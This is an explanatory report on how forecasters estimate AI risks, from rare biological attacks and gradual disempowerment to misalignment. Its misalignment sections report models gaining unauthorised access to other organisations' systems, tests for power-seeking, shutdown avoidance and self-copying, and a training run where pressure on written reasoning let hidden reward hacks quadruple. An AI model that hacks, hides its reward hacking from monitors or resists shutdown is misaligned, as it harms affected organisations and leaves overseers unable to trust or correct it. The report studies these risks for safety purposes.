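For common cybercrime, forecasters can use each method to correct the others. A risk model predicts which attacks will become more common, a panel forecasts the total, and a trend line shows whether either departs from recent experience. Insurers and police forces see new cases every week, so a modeller who is wrong about ransomware this year can improve the next year's forecast.

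If a forecast of an attack that kills 100,000 people were wrong, it would take far too long to find out from experience. If the yearly risk were 0.3%, there would be a 94% chance of no such epidemic in 20 years. If it were 1.5%, five times as high, the chance would still be 74%. Ruling out the higher figure with 95% confidence would take about 200 years without an epidemic. The AI models behind AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, forecast biological risk every week, but that doesn't produce more outcomes to check the forecasts against.

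Risk models can still help with some decisions about rare attacks, because the choice may not depend on the exact risk. Suppose AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. By the experts' estimates, safeguards would then cut the yearly risk of a major epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, saving at least 850 lives a year on average. At the $10 million per life that American regulators commonly use, that is worth $8.5 billion a year. If the experts' estimates were ten times too high, the safeguards would still be worth $850 million a year, and a government can find out whether screening orders and securing AI models would cost more than that.

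## How can slow structural harms be forecast?

A risk model for misuse starts with the attackers, but structural harm has no attackers. The people who cause it are mostly making sensible decisions about their own work and money. Forecasters can still predict some of the results, such as employment, because governments have counted workers for decades. They have much less evidence for predicting whether ordinary people will keep any influence over companies and governments.

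### How sensible choices can reduce people's influence

Suppose a country has ten insurance companies that each employ 1,000 people to decide claims, and an AI system can do the same work at a third of the cost. The first company to adopt it cuts its prices and wins customers from the other nine, which then have to adopt it too or shrink. Customers like the lower prices and quicker decisions. Many also let an AI assistant choose their policy, which saves them an evening of reading every year.

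The companies and their customers gain from these choices, but staff and customers lose influence. The claims staff could once stop all payments by going on strike, but the few dozen who remain can't. Customers could once punish a company by leaving if it treated people badly. Now their assistants compare the companies for them, and the companies design their policies to rank well with the assistants.

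Voters also lose influence if the same thing happens across the economy. The table shows an imaginary country that taxes all income at 30%. AI doubles the country's output but cuts total wages by a third, and the government pays all its extra revenue to workers' households.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 160 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 12 |
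| Tax on profits | 12 | 48 |
| Payments to workers' households | 0 | 30 |
| Workers' income after tax and payments | 42 | 58 |

Workers' households are 38% better off. But the government now raises 20% of its revenue from wages, down from 60%, so it has less to lose if workers stop cooperating, while workers depend on the government for about half of their income. Anyone who judged this country only by growth and household income, which both look good, would miss this change in who depends on whom.

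### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that changes like these could leave people permanently unable to influence the economy, culture or the state. This could happen without a jump in capabilities or any AI system seeking power, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

These institutions serve people today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also can't run without people, a less visible reason that Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. Workers earn around 60% of American national income on one common measure, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies prosper mainly by employing people and selling to them. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order. A destructive ideology tends to die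 out along with the communities that believe in it.

If AI can replace workers, officials and soldiers, this dependence ends. Deliberate control also weakens, because strikes and protests work best against someone who needs the participants' cooperation. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, whose government lives on income such as oil revenue and needs little from taxpayers. Such governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

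The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying for looser rules, which raises their profits further. Some remedies could backfire. A government that supports people who have lost their jobs protects their income but also gains power over them, as in the imaginary country. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but marginal, and a worse one in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

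People can have influence even when their work isn't needed, though. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most powerful voters in many countries. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that working people still staff the institutions that protect pensioners. We can't settle the argument from history, because no society has ever managed without most people's work.

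### Would people really put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that people hardly fight back in this account. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback loops that speed up the loss of influence but none that slow it down. Yet earlier technologies often met organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may find it easier to organise.

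The effects will also differ by country. The European Union's tradition of job protection and social insurance may soften the shock, while China's Communist Party can tightly control how companies use AI. Some early decisions will be hard to reverse, like Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which set the standard distance between rails.

Expectations can also cause harm. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks fear of very powerful AI could likewise provoke a revolt or a political clampdown before such AI exists, and calls this a "social singularity".

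Jedlička is probably right that the path won't be smooth, but the historical examples are not very reassuring. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only short-lived direct effects. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect governments with AI surveillance to suppress it, and companies and countries that hold back to fall behind. Jedlička doesn't specify when resistance would win, so we can use the critique to identify more possible futures but not to judge which is likely.

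If Kulveit and colleagues are right, researchers should measure how much companies and governments still depend on people. If Jedlička is right, they should also count attempts to limit AI, such as union contracts and new laws, and record which succeed. They should do this in each country, because a world average could hide places where people kept control.

### What economists expect from faster AI

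Growth and employment are much easier to forecast than influence, because the forecasts can eventually be checked against official statistics. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

Participants made forecasts for three speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The table shows their median forecasts with no assumption about AI progress and under the rapid scenario.

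| Measure | Latest figure | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

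The economists expected growth below the 4.1% average of the American boom from 1951 to 1973, even with AI that outperforms people at most tasks. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. AI experts expected growth of 5.3% by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts gave about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work by 2050. That would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce, a worrying possibility that the medians don't show.

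The scenarios also allow a rough estimate of how many people would leave the labour force because of AI. By 2050, the economists expected 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. The 4.2-point gap equals about 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. As with LEAP's conditional forecasts, AI may not cause the whole gap.

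It is already hard to tell which job losses AI has caused. Karger and colleagues describe an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found similar falls, but they were mostly unrelated to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. Forecasters may therefore predict employment correctly and still not know how much of the change AI caused.

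### Experts disagree about effects more than timing

Economic forecasts may conflict because some people expect powerful AI soon and others don't. Karger and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing up the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
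| Each economist's own uncertainty about how fast AI will progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how fast AI will progress | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects was therefore about 50 times as large as disagreement about its progress. A rough calculation helps explain this. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Since they expected rapid progress to raise growth by about one percentage point, that 13-point difference changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth *given* rapid progress differed much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%.

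Respondents to a February 2026 LEAP survey gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger's participants did, but the two groups' economic forecasts were nearly the same.

The result is weaker for 2050. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so if one economist expects much better AI in the 2040s and another doesn't, the calculation counts this as disagreement about AI's effects. Two people may also have imagined different AI systems from the same description. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and its prominent charts of past data may have drawn forecasts towards historical averages.

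A better forecast of when AI will reach a given ability would do little to settle the economists' disagreement. They need evidence about what happens afterwards, such as how long companies take to reorganise around AI and whether people who lose their jobs find new ones. The share of work hours assisted by AI is useful because researchers can measure it every year. If it reached 24% by 2030, adoption would have matched the economists' rapid scenario, regardless of AI's benchmark scores.

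### Will democracies become authoritarian?

In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, as measured by the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. The index currently classifies China and Russia as authoritarian. With no assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay about the same.

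Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of four or more authoritarian states and a 5% chance of five or more. Reaching four would mean two of today's eight large democracies, a group that includes the United States and India, becoming authoritarian. Forecasters who gave higher probabilities argued that AI would strengthen surveillance and censorship.

The annual index makes this question easy to settle, but its threshold is low. The index runs from 0 to 10, and a country is classed as authoritarian only at 4 or below, so a democracy could fall from 8 to 4.1 without changing the count.

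Another index is already much more alarming. Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), a University of Vienna article on ratings by the V-Dem Institute, reports that liberal democracy is back at its 1978 level worldwide and that American democracy declined more in one year than other countries' democracies did in a decade. These ratings rely on experts' judgement, which general pessimism could affect. Still, a government that tracked only the number of authoritarian states would have seen no change.

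Neither index was built to detect the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. In their account, elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to decide which laws to pass and how to write them. The forecasts also concern politics, and even the best-known AI scenarios have been less accurate about politics than about technology.

### What reading would count as a warning?

Saeri and colleagues' panel rated power centralisation among the most severe AI risks, but such ratings can't show whether power is shifting. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that might show this, but they leave open which levels would be dangerous, so the warnings in this table are only illustrations.

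| Proposed indicator | Possible warning | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | It falls below 52% by 2030, the economists' forecast for rapid progress | It can also fall because a few companies dominate their markets |
| AI's share of the economy | Spending that no person approves grows faster than total output | Official statistics don't separate AI from other capital |
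| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | Managers almost never overrule the AI | They may agree because the AI is right |
| Popular content made mainly by AI | Human work loses its audience even among people who say they prefer it | A person may have directed and edited the AI's work |
| Complexity of laws | Legislators can't explain a bill without AI | Many laws were obscure long before AI |
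| Effect of voting on policy | Large shifts in public opinion stop changing policy | Researchers already disagree about how strong this link is |

Only labour's share of income has both a long record and an obvious number to watch. The economists expect it to fall to 50% by 2050 without assuming rapid progress, so only a faster fall should count as a warning.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tries to measure influence more directly by examining real conversations with AI for signs that it is displacing people's own judgement. The potential for this rose over time in the feedback data, but the cause is uncertain because a change in who uses AI, or in who sends feedback, could produce the same rise. The study concerns individual conversations, and the link between what happens in them and a permanent loss of influence across society remains a hypothesis.

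*AI-amplified democratic backsliding* presents a pilot index of how well countries could withstand AI's effects on democracy. Scores run from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, and the top ten are all liberal democracies. The index may therefore mostly measure how democratic a country already is. A score of 60 would be a useful warning only if countries scoring 60 later declined more often than those scoring 80, and the index is too new to show whether they do.

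A more promising approach is to measure whether people could take back control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both influence and every realistic way of restoring it. A regulator could test for this by asking the insurance companies how long they would need to return to deciding claims without AI. Soon after the change, a company could rehire its old staff within weeks. Twenty years later, it might need years to train people who had never done the work. A steady rise in this time would be a warning even if prices, profits and customer satisfaction looked good.

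### Why a yes-or-no question with a date fits badly

Nobody could write resolution criteria that most people would accept for the question "Will people have lost control of the economy by 2040?" Influence comes in degrees, and some groups may lose it while others gain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that deciding which kinds of influence matter is partly a value judgement. A judge in 2040 also could not observe whether a loss was permanent.

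A small loss may also go unnoticed while there is still time to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that, in armed forces, people might notice their declining control only after they have given up authority. It suggests tracking control over time, once researchers have agreed on a clear definition of it.

Feedback loops make it especially hard to predict when slow structural harms will occur. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the example of mass unemployment leading to political instability. That instability might slow AI down, or it might prompt a government to buy more AI surveillance. Small early differences could therefore lead to opposite results.

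Thresholds cause a similar problem. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people. One of them will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Everybody ends up rioting, but if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, only the first person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so a forecaster could not distinguish them by surveying average anger. Job losses might likewise cause little unrest for years and then a great deal within weeks.

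Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by predicting quantities instead. They could give a range for labour's share of output in 2030, 2035 and 2040, and say how each range would change if AI progress were rapid. A fall to 50.1% would then count as nearly the same result as a fall to 49.9%. Such forecasts would still miss a sudden revolt.

### Mapping and simulating society

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) proposes scenario mapping and simulation to study structural risk. The framework separates harms that start with social conditions, such as competition that pushes a company to release an untested model, from harms that start with AI systems, such as a recommendation algorithm that makes people's political views more extreme. A third category covers feedback loops that make either kind worse. Kilian admits that deciding which cause came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg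 problem".

The framework can help planners find causes they had overlooked. But Kilian presents the methods as a research agenda, which contains no forecasts that anyone could score. The social media example also shows how hard scoring would be. Kilian writes that many people believe algorithms have increased political polarisation, but a common belief doesn't show how large any increase has been.

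A map can also stop too early. *What we're missing* gives the example of the economist William Stanley Jevons, who warned in the nineteenth century that Britain would run short of coal. He expected shortage to end the growth in coal use, so he never explored what would happen if growth continued and had no reason to consider climate change. Someone mapping AI's effects on jobs could make the same mistake by assuming that mass unemployment would stop companies from adopting more AI.

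Simulations make such assumptions explicit. A system dynamics model uses equations to follow quantities that affect one another, such as profits, lobbying and regulation. An agent-based model gives many simulated people or companies their own rules and calculates what they do together. Granovetter's crowd is a very simple agent-based model. To forecast a real riot with it, a modeller would need to know each person's threshold, which people may hide or not know.

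A small system dynamics model shows why matching past data is a weak test of a model. Suppose AI makes 1% of a country's major business decisions today. Competition spreads the practice until laws, strikes or customers stop it, at 30% in one version of the model and at 95% in the other. In both versions, the ratio of the share AI has taken to the share it can still take doubles every year.

| Year | Resistance stops AI at 30% | Resistance stops AI at 95% |
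|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 13.8% |
| 6 | 20.6% | 38.5% |
| 10 | 29.2% | 87.0% |

The first version resembles Jedlička's view, and the second resembles Kulveit and colleagues' view. After two years the two versions are almost identical, so either would fit the data well. By the time the difference is obvious, AI makes more than a third of the decisions in the second version.

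World3, the system dynamics model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, had a similar weakness. Its standard projection stayed fairly close to real figures for decades, but this only weakly tested the collapse it projected for the twenty-first century. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model with the same problem. The model assumes that the tasks left for people shrink to nothing within a fixed time. Wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task, so if the model is right, rising wages are not a sign of safety. Past data can help to test the rise but not the collapse, since no economy has been through a collapse of this kind.

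Modellers could set themselves a harder test by building a simulation with data up to 1999 and checking whether it predicts what cheap Chinese imports did to jobs and votes in American towns over the next decade. A simulation that failed would be a poor guide to automation. If it passed, modellers could put some trust in its forecasts of job losses over the next few years, but much less in its forecasts for an economy that hardly needs workers.

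## Can misalignment be forecast at all?

A modeller can test a simulation of job losses against past decades. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims, so nobody can test a forecast of one in that way. Small failures happen every day, however, and researchers can count them. Tests go a long way towards showing how often current AI systems will behave in ways nobody intended. Whether a more capable system will cause a catastrophe is a separate question, for which forecasters rely mostly on arguments about systems that nobody has built.

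### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests to see whether a new model deletes a user's files without permission, and the model never does. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the model fails at a rate *r*, the chance of it passing all 10,000 tests is (1 − *r*)<sup>10,000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.03%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests.

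Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that companies typically test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. Even a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To be 95% confident of no more than one failure per billion uses, a company would need about three billion tests without a failure.

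The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If the company ran 100 prompts 100 times each, it learned mostly about those prompts. With a sample of only 100 prompts, as many as 3% of customers' prompts could cause failures that it never saw.

The rate of real incidents depends just as much on what the analyst divides the count by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests and training, which gives one incident per 120 million transcripts. But it had found the first three incidents in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the model might have had internet access, or one per 47,000. This higher rate, about 2,500 times the lower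 one, is the better starting point for estimating how often such incidents happen during hacking work. The earlier search also missed the fourth incident, so the count itself may be too low.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only success or failure doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 will almost always look the same in a single test as one that always refuses. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use such small probabilities to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

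1. They take a sample of queries and estimate the *elicitation probability* of each, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can get this by sampling many answers or, more cheaply, from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.
2. They keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. They fit a line that relates these extreme probabilities to the number of queries.
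4. They extend the line to the number of queries they expect in real use.

The line is straight only on a scale that takes the logarithm twice. If each probability is written as 1 in 10<sup>*k*</sup>, *k* shrinks by the same proportion every time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third.

| Number of queries | *k* | Highest chance of failure on any one query |
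|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

A tester who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures. By measuring the same queries more finely, the company could predict that a million queries will include one that fails about 7% of the time.

The combined risk of many queries matters as well as the risk of the worst one. If a million queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the company should expect about ten failures. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the total risk could be high even when no single query regularly produced harmful answers.

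The first test of the method covered misuse, using requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst query were that close. But the average error in these forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

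The method based on near misses still did better than a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the queries, including the harmless ones. The simpler method's estimates were off by a factor of about 250 on average, and it underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the near-miss method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

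For misalignment, the researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant. They then gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Forecasts are most useful when no instructions have yet pushed the model past a 50% chance of a misaligned answer. In those cases the advantage was much smaller, with an error of 14 points compared with 18 for the bell curve.

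Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it does when it controls a real computer. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, a condition that attackers would break by changing their approach, and they never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond their sample. The fitted line describes only one model. The company has to start measuring again when it trains a more capable successor, so no one can use the method in 2026 to forecast how a system built in 2030 will behave.

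### Carlsmith's six steps

The nuclear engineers' method of breaking a disaster down into smaller failures suits AI poorly, partly because nobody can list all the failures. Jackson and colleagues also point out that an AI system can fail in a way that its output conceals, and that nobody can fully trace how it reached a decision. They describe one adaptation that sorts risks into broad bands instead of assigning precise probabilities. Assessors work forwards from what a system can do and backwards from possible harms, to see which capabilities could lead to which harms.

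*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to put a single number on the danger of misalignment. It breaks the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically at an advanced level | 65% | 65% |
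| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a flawed version that still looks attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
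| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. By 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Analysts use similar event chains for cybercrime, but they can correct several of the steps using records of attacks. In this chain, only the steps about building AI and wanting to use it have much of a record behind them. Modest changes to the probabilities also change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five by 10 to 20 points (to 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60%) gives 20%, while lowering them by the same amounts gives 0.7%, a roughly thirtyfold difference.

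Some critics think such chains make the danger look too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so an analyst can make almost anything look improbable by adding steps. Six steps at 80% each give an overall probability of 26%. If the analyst splits every step in two and people again say 80% for each, the result falls to 7%, even though the actual risk is the same.

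People also find it hard to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. To estimate the probability that humanity would permanently lose power, they must picture a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The probability would be lower if governments in that world were shutting AI systems down, and higher if the damage showed that nobody could stop the systems. Someone who pictures today's world instead could give an estimate that is too high or too low.

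A single chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Sceptics have the opposite complaint, that long arguments about the future are usually wrong somewhere and deserve little weight, however plausible each step sounds. People worried about AI can reply that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If it required six things with an 80% chance each, the chance of survival would be 26% and the chance of catastrophe 74%. The same six steps can therefore put the chance of catastrophe at either 26% or 74%, depending on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that needs all of them. Multiplication can't settle which description is right. Carlsmith's chain helps find the step on which two people disagree, but its total is too fragile to rely on.

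### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to settle such a disagreement in April and May 2023, in the adversarial collaboration that followed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned experts. For eight weeks the two groups read, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

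| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

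The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, and many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the failure to converge. Both groups agreed that very capable AI was coming, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how fast. The concerned group placed most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over a thousand years.

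Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the institute expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points.

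Such a small effect is less surprising than it looks. Anyone who expects a piece of evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% gives a 5% chance to an alarming demonstration by 2030, and would go up to 1% after seeing one. If no demonstration comes, the sceptic should go down only to about 0.07%. The sceptic should therefore think the estimate will probably change very little.

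Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid end of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. This group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

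Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what that last difference means. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while people who expect continuity can point to the past. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, and that an argument is probably weak if it doesn't persuade people with a good forecasting record.

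That reply is weaker because the sceptics earned their record on events a few months away, not on distant catastrophes. Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't show which view is right. Asking AI models, as the AIRO dashboard does, doesn't settle the disagreement either, since they work from the same published arguments.

The sceptics discounted theory but said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour seriously. That standard is reasonable as long as researchers can recognise the behaviour when it occurs.

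### When training distorts the measurement

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, also called specification gaming. A drop in these signs can be a setback even though it looks like progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run where this happened.

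In this run, training put pressure on the written reasoning as well as on the answers. Words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the answers associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 initial hacks, assuming that hacks also increased by 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
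|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 112 | 459 |

Reading only the reasoning would have suggested a modest fall in hacks, and counting suspicious words would have suggested a very large one, while hidden hacks actually quadrupled. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often, which is good evidence that the pressure made the model mention them less. Google studied one small run that was not part of any product, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

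This is worse for a forecaster than ordinary noise, because more data would have made the downward trend in suspicious words look more certain without making it more accurate. Newer models can also sometimes recognise a test or control what their reasoning reveals, so a clean record may partly reflect the limits of what developers can see.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an unusually detailed attempt to assess misalignment in current models. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that this is up from "very low" in the previous report.

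Anthropic states its probabilities in words. It thinks its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It bases this on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. It thinks each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely".

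Four moderately strong kinds of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each kind would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3<sup>4</sup> is 0.8%), but if the same blind spot causes every miss, all four would miss it 30% of the time. Nobody knows how much the misses overlap, because nobody has a set of secretly misaligned leading models to test these kinds of evidence on.

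Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's external assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

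The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR's reason matters more for forecasting than its verdict. If a model is too weak to do great harm, the absence of great harm is no evidence that its aims are good, because a misaligned model would have left the same record. The argument also weakens as models improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A jump in capability could therefore remove the main reason for calling the risk low before anyone had found a better one.

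### Predicting traits from training

Researchers would have earlier warning if they could work out from the training process which traits a model will acquire. Some have borrowed a tool from evolutionary biology, the equation that George Price published in 1970. In its simplest form, it states that

change in a trait's average = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* measures the trait, *w* is how strongly training reinforces each answer, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Cov is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is positive when answers with more of the trait get more reinforcement.

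Suppose a model bluffs, or claims more certainty than it has, in 10% of its answers. Graders like confident writing, so bluffing answers get 1.2 units of reinforcement and the others get 1. The average reinforcement is 1.02, and the covariance between bluffing and reinforcement is 0.018. Dividing the covariance by the average gives the increase in bluffing after one round, which is 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8%. If the advantage stays the same, the model will bluff in 41% of its answers after ten rounds and 81% after twenty. Bluffing spreads, though nobody meant to reward it, because it occurs alongside the confident writing that graders reward.

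*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with a very simple artificial model, essentially a table of possible answers. The researchers rewarded only the quality of the answers and varied how strongly another trait correlated with quality and how common that trait was at the start. The equation tracked the trait's rise and fall very well. A trait could not spread if none of the possible answers displayed it, however useful it would have been.

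*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) extends the approach to language models. (RL is reinforcement learning.) Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper's method, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks a change in how often a trait appears into the separate training pressures behind it. The researchers checked the method on several models and training set-ups.

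Explaining a change is easier than forecasting one. The full Price equation is true by arithmetic for any population, so a close fit mainly shows that the researchers measured its terms correctly. To forecast how common bluffing will be in twenty rounds, they would also have to know whether bluffing will keep its 20% advantage, which it could lose if graders learn to spot it. That might happen after only five rounds.

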